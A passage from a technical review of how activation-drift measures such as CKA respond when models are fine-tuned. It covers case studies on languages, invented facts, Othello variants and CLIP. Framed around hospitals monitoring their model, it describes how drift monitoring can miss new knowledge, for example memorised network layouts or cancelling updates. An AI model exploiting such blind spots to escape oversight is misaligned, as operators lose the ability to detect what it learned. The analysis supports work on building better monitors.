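After each language, Wu ran 128 mathematics problems and 64 programming problems through the model and measured its direct drift from the original model at the input to the final output layer. The table gives the results after all seven languages. *Loss* measures how improbable a reference solution is under the model, so lower loss is better.

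| | Memory table | Shared adapter | Merged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct drift, mathematics | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Direct drift, code | 15% | 39% | 35% |
| CKA with the original, mathematics | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| CKA with the original, code | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Change in loss, mathematics | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Change in loss, code | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Right answers just after each language, of 448 | 283 | 340 | 336 |
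| Right answers after all seven languages, of 448 | 255 | 295 | 309 |

### Equal learning and unequal drift

The two adapter routes make the fairest comparison because they learned almost equally well, with 340 and 336 right answers. Yet their drift on mathematics was 97% and 64%. The merged adapters drifted less and also forgot less, so their model ended up with more knowledge of the seven languages. On code, drift was 39% and 35%, so an operator whose probe set contained only programming problems would have concluded that the two routes changed the model about equally.

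The memory table is harder to judge because it learned less. It gave 13 right answers out of 64 in Northern Sami, compared with 31 or 32 for the adapters, and 6 in Navajo, compared with 23. Weaker learning may explain some of its low drift, but probably not most of it, because the table gave 83% as many right answers as the shared adapter with 27% as much drift.

Armenian, the third language, gives a cleaner comparison because the three methods taught it almost equally well, with 61, 63 and 64 of the 64 test words right. While the model learned Armenian, its drift from the original on mathematics rose from 22% to 25% with the memory table, from 49% to 52% with merged adapters, and from 49% to 75% with the shared adapter.

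None of the routes taught the model any mathematics, but the shared adapter, which had the largest mathematics drift, also had the largest improvement in mathematics loss. Judged by loss, an operator would have been wrong to treat the drift as damage. But when the models had to write out their own solutions, the number of correct ones fell from 71 to 32 of 128 with the shared adapter and rose to 94 with merged adapters. Much of this difference was in the form of the answers. The scoring program could find no final answer in 96 of the shared adapter's solutions, compared with 56 of the original model's and 33 of the merged model's. Seven rounds of training on one-word answers may well have changed how the model finishes a solution. Some of the drift could reflect that change rather than new knowledge or lost mathematics.

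### Three rankings of the same routes

On mathematics, CKA places the merged model furthest from the original, whereas direct drift, which also registers rotation and scaling, places the shared adapter furthest. The measures may also disagree because some inputs moved much further than others. With the memory table, the median problem moved about equally far in mathematics (13.5%) and programming (12.5%), but CKA was 0.63 for mathematics and 0.99 for programming. The most affected 5% of mathematics problems moved by at least 58%, compared with 24% for programming. Davari and colleagues showed that a few inputs that move far can lower CKA sharply, and that may have happened here.

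The ranking changes again for words in the languages the model had already learned. Wu measured how far the activations for each language's test words moved between the end of training on that language and the end of the whole sequence. They moved by an average of 39% with the memory table, 38% with the shared adapter and 30% with merged adapters. The memory table, previously the stable option, drifted most on five of the six languages.

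If training has changed none of the table rows that an input looks up, the input's activations stay exactly the same at every layer. General mathematics and code seldom use the rows that the language examples changed. The language examples share rows with each other, including those for the standard wording around every question, so training on each new language changes the activations for earlier ones. Wu finds that forgetting tracks this drift on earlier languages, not the drift on general inputs.

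### Updates that cancel out

The memory table's drift on mathematics was 25% after the first language and stayed between 21% and 26% for the rest of the sequence, although the model kept learning. Unlike Kim and colleagues' measure, direct drift has no upper limit, and it reached 97% with the shared adapter. The memory table's drift stayed level because successive updates partly undid each other.

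Let $v_j$ be the movement of one input's activation vector during update $j$. The total movement $e$ is the sum of these steps, and its squared length is

$$\lVert e\rVert^2=\sum_j\lVert v_j\rVert^2+2\sum_{a<b}v_a\cdot v_b .$$

Wu calls this a *telescoping identity*. The first sum depends only on how large the steps were, while the second depends on whether the steps pointed the same way.

Suppose April's update moves the activation vector of one radiograph by (3, 0), and May's moves it by (−2, 1). The steps have squared lengths of 9 and 5 and a dot product of −6, so the squared length of the total move, (1, 1), is $9+5-12=2$. If May's update had moved the vector by (2, 1) instead, the step would have been just as long, but the squared length of the total move would have been $9+5+12=26$. An operator who compared each snapshot only with the one before would measure the same two distances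 in both cases, although the vector ends up 3.6 times as far from its starting point in the second.

The ratio of the squared total to the sum of the squared steps is below 1 when the steps cancel overall and above 1 when they reinforce each other. In the example, the ratio is 2/14 (0.14) in the first case and 26/14 (1.86) in the second. Wu computed the same ratio for the mathematics problems. The last column below gives the drift that steps of the same size would have produced if their dot products had summed to zero.

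| Route | Sum of squared steps | Ratio | Actual drift | Drift without cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 0.48 | 0.15 | 26% | 69% |
| Shared adapter | 1.70 | 0.56 | 97% | 130% |
| Merged adapters | 1.02 | 0.41 | 64% | 101% |

Steps partly cancelled out in every route, but far more in the memory table. From the second language onwards, the root-mean-square size of its steps was about 26% of the original activations, and the final model was also about 26% away from the original. If the hospitals' model behaved like this, it would differ by about 26% from the previous month's version every month, and by about 26% from the March version after half a year. The hospitals could not tell from either series whether the model had stopped learning.

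The same arithmetic affects any drift bound that covers a long period. Twelve monthly updates that each move the activations by 10% of their original size add up to 120% if they all point the same way, about 35% if they are perpendicular to each other, and less if they cancel. The model could learn the same amount in every case.

### Why probes can miss an update

Wu also gives a formula that helps to explain how equal learning can produce unequal drift. Let $K$ be the table of probe activations that enter one layer, and let $D$ be the change that an update makes to that layer's weights. The singular value decomposition breaks $D$ into separate directions. Each has a size $\sigma_j$ and a unit vector $v_j$, which picks out the pattern of incoming activity that the change acts on. If the incoming activations stay fixed, the squared change in the layer's output is

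$$\lVert KD\rVert_F^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\lVert Kv_j\rVert^2 .$$

How far an update moves a probe input therefore depends on how much the input's activations overlap with the update's directions. Suppose an update has a single direction of size 2. A probe input whose component along that direction is 3 moves by 6, and one whose component is 0.1 moves by 0.2, though the model has learned the same thing in both cases. In a deep network, changes in earlier layers also alter $K$, which makes the effect harder to predict.

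The shared adapter keeps reusing the same small matrices, so its total change to any weight matrix can span at most 16 directions. Seven merged adapters can span up to 112, which leaves more room for training on a new language to avoid the directions that older material uses. This may be why the shared adapter drifted more, but the experiment didn't vary the number of directions on its own.

### One training seed

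All of these figures come from a single training seed and one order of languages, with no noise floor for comparison. The French medical study showed how much drift a change of seed alone can cause. After the fifth language, drift on mathematics was 76% with merged adapters and 67% with the shared one, the reverse of the final order, so it's not safe to conclude that shared adapters always drift more. The finding that the memory table drifts less on general inputs is more secure, since its drift was well below that of both adapter routes after every language.

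Wu repeated the sequence on a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, after adding an empty memory table to it. The final order was the same, with mathematics drift of 5% for the table, 69% for the shared adapter and 39% for the merged adapters. After all seven languages, the shared adapter answered 33.9% of the test words correctly and the merged adapters 49.8%. Here too, the method that drifted less retained more, but the merged adapters had trained on a larger set of examples, so the lessons weren't equal.

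### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The three routes differed in where they stored the new material. Methods can also differ in which answers they train the model on. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on answers that someone else wrote. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning to teach a 3-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. They compared the trained models with the original on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. For models with similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

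The measure was a version of CKA called CKNNA, which looks only at inputs that are close to each other. Let $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ be the centred tables of similarities between paragraphs in the two models. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be 1 if paragraphs $i$ and $j$ are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours in both models, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

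Setting $\alpha_{ij}$ to 1 for every pair would give ordinary CKA. Leaving out distant pairs makes the score depend on local structure, such as whether two paragraphs about rivers still resemble each other, and not on how far they are from paragraphs about tax law.

The denominator in the formula above covers only pairs that are neighbours in both models, so a pair that stops being neighbours drops out of the calculation. Suppose each model has 100 pairs of close neighbours, all equally similar, and 56 of these pairs are the same in both. The formula uses only those 56 and gives a score of 1. If each sum in the denominator covered all the neighbours in its own model, the score would be 56/100, or 0.56. An operator using the measure would need to know which version the software computes, and should probably also report the number of shared neighbours.

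Similar accuracy on the new task doesn't mean the two models had learned the same things overall. The written answers for supervised training came from other language models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, so the supervised models were also learning to write like them. Supervised training also reduced performance on unrelated benchmarks much more than reinforcement learning, which left it nearly unchanged. Style and forgetting therefore probably explain part of the lower similarity. Nothing in the results suggests that the supervised model knew more about the world, and it may have known less, even though its similarity of 0.56 would look like the stronger sign of widening to someone monitoring drift.

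Shenfeld and colleagues trace the difference in forgetting to the source of the training answers. Training the model only on its own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning did. In a small image network, supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than the reinforcement learning itself. The hospitals could similarly train on reports that radiologists have rewritten, or on the model's own drafts that radiologists approved without changes. The second might well produce less drift for the same improvement in radiology, so switching between them could look like a change in how fast the model was learning.

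A similarity of 0.94 also doesn't show that little has changed inside the model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, to track a model through reinforcement learning. By the end, about 28% of the features that were active in either the original or the trained model were active in only one of them. The largest change in any feature was more than four times as great at layer 27 as at layers 6 and 13, so a score from a middle layer could miss much of the change. However, the features left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and some of the turnover may be existing information encoded differently.

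Drift also depends on the starting model. In *PRISM* (2026), an additional stage of training lowered CKA in one model most at the output layer on mathematics problems. In another model, CKA fell most on web text, and in a third, the change spread across the later middle layers. Two hospitals that started from different models couldn't assume that they should monitor the same layer or use the same probe set.

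Sometimes the better model is the one that has drifted less. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) used labels from a weaker model to train *reward models*, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. The best reward model was trained with a mild penalty for moving away from the original, and it drifted less than those trained without a penalty. A much stronger penalty reduced drift further but could restrict learning too much. In Si and Qin's work, by contrast, image networks that drifted less learned new tasks more slowly. An operator can't assume either relationship holds for a model without testing it.

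### Ten thousand unfamiliar facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which the new knowledge was easier to count. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter language model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. Some versions learned about places with realistic names, such as Bergadena (a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena). Another learned about places with random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

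Drift was measured throughout training as one minus the cosine between the model's old and new activation vectors at layer 14 of 28, averaged over real places that the model already knew and that the training data left out.

They also tried *self-distillation*, using a copy of the model from early in training as the reference. This is a form of the learning-without-forgetting method that Si and Qin used.

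| Names of the new places | Training method | Drift of known places | Accuracy lost on known places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Ordinary fine-tuning | About 11% | About 10 points |
| Realistic | Self-distillation | About 5% | About 3 points |
| Random identifiers | Ordinary fine-tuning | About 5% | About 2 points |

These percentages are not comparable with Wu's figures for direct drift. If the vectors kept their lengths, the formula from the introduction converts 11% to a direct drift of about 47%, and 5% to about 32%.

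With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned all 10,000 invented facts whichever kind of name the places had, yet drift was 11% with one kind and 5% with the other. The evidence is less exact for self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues report that the model learned the invented facts about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, but took somewhat longer. They give precise figures for a separate experiment with 8,000 real facts new to the model, which learned 94.6% of them with ordinary fine-tuning and 93.4% with self-distillation, a difference of roughly 100 facts. A gap that small is unlikely to explain why drift was twice as high without self-distillation.

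Most of the 5% drift had little to do with the new facts. In all three cases, drift rose to about that level during the first pass through the training data, while the model was learning the format of the questions. That level is a kind of noise floor, which only ordinary fine-tuning on realistic names later exceeded.

The excess seems to arise because the new places resemble the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate sets of names by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with random ones. Before any training, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's representations of each of the four sets and those of real cities. After training on 10,000 facts of each kind, accuracy on real places fell by 2.1 points for random identifiers (similarity 0.45), 3.8 and 7.2 points for the intermediate sets (0.58 and 0.64), and 10.3 points for realistic names (0.71).

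They explain this by treating the model as a memory that stores each fact under the representation of its subject. Training on a new fact then changes the answer for an old subject in proportion to the dot product of the two subjects' representations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, while learning the same about Loc_fcfb46ee hardly affects it. As in Wu's formula, the effect on a probe depends on both the size of the update and the probe's overlap with the new material.

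Ordinary fine-tuning on realistic names changed the cosine similarity between pairs of known places by about 0.07 on average, compared with 0.02 for self-distillation on the same facts. The real places therefore did not simply shift together, which a measure such as CKA might not have detected. A measure based on similarities between inputs should also have registered more change under ordinary fine-tuning.

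The result for random identifiers is the most worrying for the hospitals. The model memorised 10,000 new facts, and drift on familiar material was no higher than learning a question format would produce. Even with a million such facts, the model lost at most 4 points of accuracy on known places. Server names and network addresses resemble random identifiers like Loc_fcfb46ee much more than they resemble anything in a radiology report. If the result carries over, the hospitals' model could memorise much of their network layout while the drift in its activations on old radiographs stayed close to the noise floor.

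## Board-game models that learn a second set of rules

Kaplan and colleagues taught their model 10,000 facts, which were easy to count but mostly unrelated. Rules are a different kind of knowledge, because a model has to apply them to new situations. Board games make this knowledge easy to check, since any list of moves leads to exactly one correct board position, and researchers can test whether a network's activations contain it. If the network also learns a game with different rules, researchers know on which squares the two sets of rules give different results.

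### A network that keeps track of the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on lists of moves from 20 million random games. Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers of 512 units. It learned only to predict legal next moves, and nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. In new games, its preferred move was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was 0.02% for a copy trained without games that used one particular opening move of the four possible, so memorised games can't explain the result.

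Li and colleagues then tried to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A small nonlinear network was wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, and linear probes were then wrong only 0.4% of the time. The earlier linear probes had missed the information because of how the discs were labelled, and a hospital that probed its model for knowledge of a new subject could miss it in the same way.

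Researchers call a representation like this a *world model* because the state of the thing it describes can be reconstructed from it. To check that the network uses this representation, Nanda and colleagues changed an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding the probe's direction for "this square is mine" to the activations. The network's predictions then differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.10 moves, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

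### Four games on one board

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of the same size on two games at once. The paper defines a game by its starting position, its rule for which moves are legal and its rule for how a move changes the board.

| Game | Difference from ordinary Othello |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour |
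| DelFlank | The first discs start spread out, a move is legal next to any of the player's own discs, and trapped discs disappear |
| Iago | The rules are the same, but each square goes by another square's name |

Each network trained on 20 million games of each kind. Because some games allow more legal moves than others, raw accuracy would not be comparable, so Chawla and colleagues use the score

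$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,U)}.$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution of next moves, $Q$ is the network's prediction, $U$ is a uniform guess, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly one distribution predicts another. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0. Learning a variant as well barely lowered the score on ordinary Othello. A network that had learned only ordinary Othello scored 0.995, and those that had also learned a variant scored 0.991 or 0.992.

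These games have far more in common than radiology and hospital computer systems do. NoMidFlip is so close to ordinary Othello that learning it is arguably refinement. DelFlank is a better stand-in for widening because it differs from ordinary Othello in all three parts of the definition.

### Two boards in one network

Chawla and colleagues fitted a separate set of probes for each game. With 64 squares and three possible states per square, each set has 192 directions, each a list of 512 numbers. They compared matching directions, such as the two for "square C3 is mine", by the cosine of the angle between them. They then rotated one whole set to align it as closely as possible with the other, as Procrustes distance does, and repeated the comparison.

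| Compared with ordinary Othello | Cosine before alignment | Cosine after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | About 0.95 in early and late layers | Slightly higher, by 0.05 at most |
| DelFlank | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | About 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Shuffled probes | About 0.03 | 0.68 |

The similarities in the first column are a poor measure of how different the rules are. Iago has exactly the same rules as ordinary Othello, yet its similarity is no higher than chance, while DelFlank has different rules throughout and scores 0.67. After alignment, DelFlank correctly ranks last, but the three games score so close together that the differences look minor.

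### What a rotation can match by chance

The shuffled probes are needed to interpret the second column. Their directions no longer correspond to each other, yet a rotation still raises their average cosine from 0.03 to 0.68. A cosine of 0.67 after alignment would therefore not be evidence of shared structure, but DelFlank reaches 0.67 before alignment, which is strong evidence of it.

If one model represents two board squares as directions at right angles to each other, and another model represents two drugs as directions at right angles, some rotation will map the first pair exactly onto the second, although squares have nothing to do with drugs. A 512-dimensional space can hold 512 directions that are all at right angles to one another, and random directions in it are nearly at right angles. A rotation of that space has 130,816 adjustable numbers, more than the 98,304 that specify a set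 of 192 directions.

For two sets of $k$ independent random directions in $d$ dimensions, with $k$ no larger than $d$ and both large, random matrix theory gives an average cosine after the best rotation of about

$$1-\frac{k}{4d}.$$

With 192 directions in 512 dimensions, that is 0.91. The shuffled probes score lower, probably because real probe directions are not independent. A square that is "mine" can't also be "yours" or "empty", so the three directions for one square tend to point away from each other. Rotation preserves the angles within a set, so it can't align two directions that point away from each other with two that are at right angles.

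The aligned score therefore measures whether the vectors in the two sets have the same lengths and the same angles between them. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves a bound that holds whatever the vectors encode. If the tables of dot products within two sets of vectors in $d$ dimensions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in Frobenius norm, some rotation or reflection brings the sets to within $(2d)^{1/4}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of each other.

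Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the pairing between the two tables many times, take a high percentile of the resulting scores as the new zero, and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. If we use 0.68 as the zero for simplicity, DelFlank's 0.90 becomes 0.69 and Iago's 0.98 becomes 0.94. The shared structure is real in both cases, but DelFlank's match is much weaker than 0.90 suggests.

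The problem also affects operators who compare activations directly. By the same formula, two unrelated tables of random numbers with 500 inputs and 1,024 units have a Procrustes similarity of about 0.88, higher than their CKA of 0.67. As with CKA, the hospitals could find the baseline for their own activations by shuffling.

Chawla and colleagues also ran a test on Iago that rules out chance alignment. They fitted one rotation to paired activations from the two games, pooled over all layers, and applied it to the network's activations at a single layer during new games of ordinary Othello. The network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, whichever of the first seven layers they rotated. Without the rotation, $\alpha$ was −2.9, far worse than guessing. Rotating the eighth layer worked only near the start of a game, because by that layer the network has already done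 its computation under ordinary Othello's naming scheme.

### One game's probe on the other game's board

Similar directions may not have the same effect on a network's predictions, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the editing experiment with the probes exchanged. They used the probe for one game to turn over or erase a disc while the network was predicting moves in the other, and counted the errors in its predictions. The exchanged probe worked nearly as well as the game's own probe, even for DelFlank, where the directions agreed only moderately before alignment. They made each edit at all eight layers, which may have been more than necessary, so they can't say how well the exchange would work at a single layer.

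One network can play by two sets of rules using largely the same representation of the board. If a specialised model extended its existing representations to a second subject in this way, it could learn a good deal without much change in their overall geometry. A drift threshold could therefore fail to detect the new knowledge.

### Where the two games separate

The network can't rely only on a shared board representation, because it has to predict different moves in the two games. Many openings are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. For each square, Chawla and colleagues calculated how often its state differed between the two games after the same moves, and compared this with how much its probe directions differed. The frequency of different states explained 35% of the variation in the probe differences at layer 5, 73% at layer 6 and 95% at layer 8.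 The directions for "empty" hardly differed, because in both games a square stays occupied once someone has played there.

Chawla and colleagues traced the separation to a few components in the middle of the network. At layer 4, the part of the layer that processes each move separately produces a signal mainly for squares where the two rules give different results. At layer 5, a single *attention head*, a component that brings in information from earlier moves, passes the signal on. Of the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one of the two games, a share of 0.48 went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. That share fell to 0.01 when the researchers strengthened the signal in favour of NoMidFlip, and rose to 0.68 when they pushed it the other way.

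With these components switched off, the network still gave 96.4% of its probability to legal moves, down from 99.9%. The probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, but still reached just 1.15%. Selecting the right rules therefore depends on a small part of the network that has little effect on most predictions. An operator whose probe set contained only positions where the games agree would almost certainly miss it.

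DelFlank behaves differently, because hardly any of its games stay legal in ordinary Othello for long. Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 of 20 million random DelFlank games to be legal in both games at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. On longer move sequences that are legal in both, probes at layer 5 recovered the ordinary Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network was in effect processing these sequences as ordinary Othello. Steering it towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised accuracy for the DelFlank board to 77%, while steering at layer 5 had essentially no effect on its choice of moves.

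This is an example of the problem with using old radiographs as a probe set. The network plays DelFlank nearly perfectly ($\alpha$ = 0.995), but its activations represent the DelFlank board poorly when the input looks like the other game.

### Rules learned together and rules learned later

All these comparisons are between two games inside one finished network, and none compares a network before and after it learned the second game. Training on both games from the start favours a board representation that suits both. A network that already plays ordinary Othello might store a new game elsewhere, or change its old representation to accommodate it. Chawla and colleagues also trained each network only once, on equal numbers of games of each type, whereas a new subject would probably be a tiny part of a hospital's monthly update.

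No published study seems to have taught a trained Othello network a second game and compared the snapshots. The experiment would take fairly little work, since Chawla and colleagues have released their code, data and trained networks. One copy of the ordinary Othello network would continue training on a mixture that included DelFlank, and a control copy would train for the same length of time on ordinary Othello alone.

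Related work has added new tasks after initial training but measured something else. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) reports how often game-playing networks win after fine-tuning on a new variant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes Othello networks that made legal moves nearly 100% of the time but did not rely on the board when they learned small new tasks. A model that has a world model may therefore not use it in later learning.

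The closest experiment uses a map instead of a board. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven kinds of question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or whether two lines between cities cross. The training data contained only code names and answers, not coordinates, but a linear probe could recover each city's position. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic by fine-tuning the model on some of the question types while replaying old examples.

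When the network learned the new cities through questions about angles, it could use them to a significant extent in all the other types of question, but when it learned them through distances, it could use them only for distances. Park also tested pairs of question types, fitting a probe to 4,000 of the old cities and using it to locate the new ones. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when distance was one of the two types. Park suggests that in those cases the network had stored the new cities in "hidden spaces" outside the map it used for the old ones.

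Another network had the invented cities in its training data from the beginning, and the probe located them as accurately as the other cities. So a network that shares its geometry across material learned together may not extend it to material added later. The sharing in *MetaOthello* therefore may not carry over to monthly updates. Park's evidence comes from small networks, and Park describes the link between question type and poor integration as a correlation.

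Park uses CKA to compare separately trained networks, so the scores don't show whether the old cities would drift more when new ones join the map or when they end up outside it. During the original training, the layout of the cities in the activations was essentially fixed after about the first 15%, while the network's accuracy kept rising. An operator who took the first snapshot at that point would have seen very little drift for most of the time the network was improving.

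## Whether drift predicts lost ability

A model can learn a good deal without much drift, as Park's network did, but drift may better predict what a model loses. Training a general model on a narrow subject often makes it worse at other things, and in a recent experiment CKA ranked such models almost perfectly by how much general ability they had kept. If that result holds widely, a hospital that treats large drift as a sign of widening knowledge may often be looking at a model that has lost general ability.

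### A general image model trained on narrow tasks

CLIP is an image model trained on pictures paired with text. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture's activations with those for phrases such as "a photo of a bridge" and choosing the closest, so it can recognise classes it was not specifically trained on. Its accuracy on such classes is called *zero-shot accuracy*. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) measured how much of this accuracy remained after CLIP was fine-tuned on a narrow task.

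Xia began with two tasks, classifying land use in satellite images and recognising breeds of cat and dog. For each task, Xia tested two training methods, updating all the weights of the image encoder and training low-rank adapters (LoRA). Xia ran each method at four learning rates (which set the size of each training step) with three random seeds per rate, for a total of 48 core runs. After settling on an analysis, Xia added 48 held-out runs on two new tasks, textures and traffic signs, to check whether the conclusions still held.

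The probe set was a few hundred unlabelled images from the task itself, such as 200 satellite images kept out of training. Xia computed linear CKA between the original and fine-tuned encoders at each of the 12 layers and averaged the scores. *Retention* is the share of the original zero-shot accuracy that remains, measured mainly on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday photographs in 100 classes. The original model classified 61.3% of these photographs correctly, so a retention of 41% means an accuracy of about 25%.

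The rank correlation between CKA and retention was 0.960 for the core runs and 0.952 for the held-out runs. On two other collections, photographs of food and artistic renderings of objects, it was between 0.89 and 0.94. The table gives the settings that did best on validation images, averaged over the three seeds.

| Task | Weights trained | Accuracy on the task | CKA with the original | Retention |
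|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | All | 97.2% | 0.802 | 41.2% |
| Satellite images | LoRA | 95.2% | 0.900 | 86.4% |
| Pets | All | 88.3% | 0.676 | 21.8% |
| Pets | LoRA | 89.9% | 0.935 | 97.7% |
| Textures | All | 71.8% | 0.743 | 21.4% |
| Textures | LoRA | 71.2% | 0.945 | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs | All | 94.6% | 0.711 | 7.0% |
| Traffic signs | LoRA | 80.8% | 0.876 | 67.2% |

Overall, drift tracked CLIP's loss of general ability far more closely than its learning of the new task. On textures, CLIP learned the task equally well with both methods, but full fine-tuning caused nearly five times as much drift (0.257 compared with 0.055) and erased most of the model's general ability. On pets, the version that drifted more was also slightly less accurate on the task. Much more drift came with much more learning only on traffic signs.

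CKA was better at predicting which runs lost more ability than how much they lost. Full fine-tuning on traffic signs left a higher CKA than full fine-tuning on pets (0.711 compared with 0.676), but retention was only a third as high. An operator who calibrated a CKA threshold on one task would have misjudged the other.

The result is still encouraging for anyone with a narrow probe set. Satellite images alone were enough to rank the runs by how much ability they had lost on everyday photographs, so nobody had to guess which photographs to use. The order of the runs hardly changed after the first of six passes through the training data, so CKA at that point already had a correlation of 0.959 with retention at the end.

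### What the learning rate explains

Higher learning rates move the activations further and also erase more of the model's earlier ability. With full fine-tuning on satellite images, retention fell from 55.0% at the lowest learning rate to 3.7% at the highest. Much of the correlation between CKA and retention could therefore come from the learning rate, which the operator chose and already knows. Within a single task and method, where only the learning rate and the seed differed, the average correlation was lower, at 0.787.

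Simpler measures predicted retention almost as well as CKA. In the core runs, retention had a correlation of −0.84 with the relative change in the weights, which can be measured without probe images, and −0.92 with the change in the direction of the encoder's output vectors. Because these runs covered only 16 combinations of task, method and learning rate, Xia could not show statistically that CKA was better than either measure.

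Choosing between similar models is harder than ranking very different ones. Among the satellite runs whose validation accuracy was within two points of the best, picking by CKA gave a model with 50.1% retention, compared with an average of 41.2% for picking at random. The hospitals would also be choosing between similar models. They would probably use the same learning rate every month, so their updates would differ because of the reports and images. Xia did not test whether CKA can rank runs that differ only in their data.

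In one check, Xia directly varied how far the encoder moved by averaging its original and fine-tuned weights. On satellite images, going halfway back raised retention from 43.9% to 90.8% and left accuracy on the task at 94.5%. Moving the weights back therefore restores general ability, but as Xia points out, this doesn't show that the change in the activations caused the loss.

The study is a small, single-author preprint that covers one family of models and short training runs. Its runs also can't show how CKA would respond to a substantial gain in general ability, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't change that. CLIP started with a great deal of general ability and either lost some or roughly kept it in each run. The highest retention that Xia reports is 100.8%.

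### Familiar scenes and altered ones

Xia's training method did nothing to protect old abilities. When developers replay old examples during training, activations on familiar inputs may stay stable while the model gets worse on other inputs. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Pi0, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction.

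The researchers used four sets of ten simulated tasks. In each set, Pi0 learned the tasks one after another, with every training batch split evenly between the current task and stored examples of earlier ones. The researchers saved a snapshot of the model after each task and tested it in familiar and altered scenes. The alterations changed the background, lighting, camera angle, object layout, the robot's starting position or the wording of the instruction, or added noise to the images.

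| Set of tasks | Success when just learned, familiar scenes | Success when just learned, altered scenes | Average later fall, familiar scenes | Average later fall, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bowl in different places | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Different objects | 0.91 | 0.64 | −0.01 | 0.48 |
| Different goals | 0.72 | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| Everything varies | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.16 |

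A negative fall means the model improved. The model forgot almost nothing in familiar scenes, but in altered scenes its success rate often dropped to about zero after it had learned one or two more tasks. The fall in the last row is smaller because the success rate was low to begin with.

Ruiz and colleagues then ran recorded episodes of each task through the snapshot saved just after that task and the final snapshot, and computed CKA between the two. In familiar scenes, CKA stayed high in every part of the model. In altered scenes, the part that processes images had drifted hardly any further, with a difference of at most 0.02, and the part that combines images and words had drifted slightly further. The part that produces movements showed the largest difference, but its scores varied a lot between tasks and partly reflected the random noise it takes as input.

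A hospital in this position would see little drift and good accuracy on its old radiographs, but would miss a serious loss of accuracy on images from a new scanner. Adding altered radiographs to the probe set would help only if the hospital also looked at the right layers, and even there performance might collapse while CKA changed only slightly. The choice of alteration may matter less. In the part of the model that combines images and words, the tasks and snapshots with the most drift under one alteration tended to have the most under the others, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.84. Radiographs with altered brightness might therefore show in which months the model had also become worse at handling a different camera position.

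The model may have lost ability while keeping much of the relevant information. Ruiz and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the position of the object the robot was handling. Probes fitted on familiar scenes did worse on altered scenes than a constant guess, but probes fitted on the altered scenes themselves recovered much of the information. The later parts of the model may have been unable to use it. But these tests compare scenes within one snapshot, so they don't show when the mismatch arose.

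The evidence comes from one model, one replay method and one random seed. The recorded episodes also complicate the results, because the final snapshot produced those for familiar scenes and earlier snapshots produced those for altered scenes. Ruiz and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the differences in CKA.

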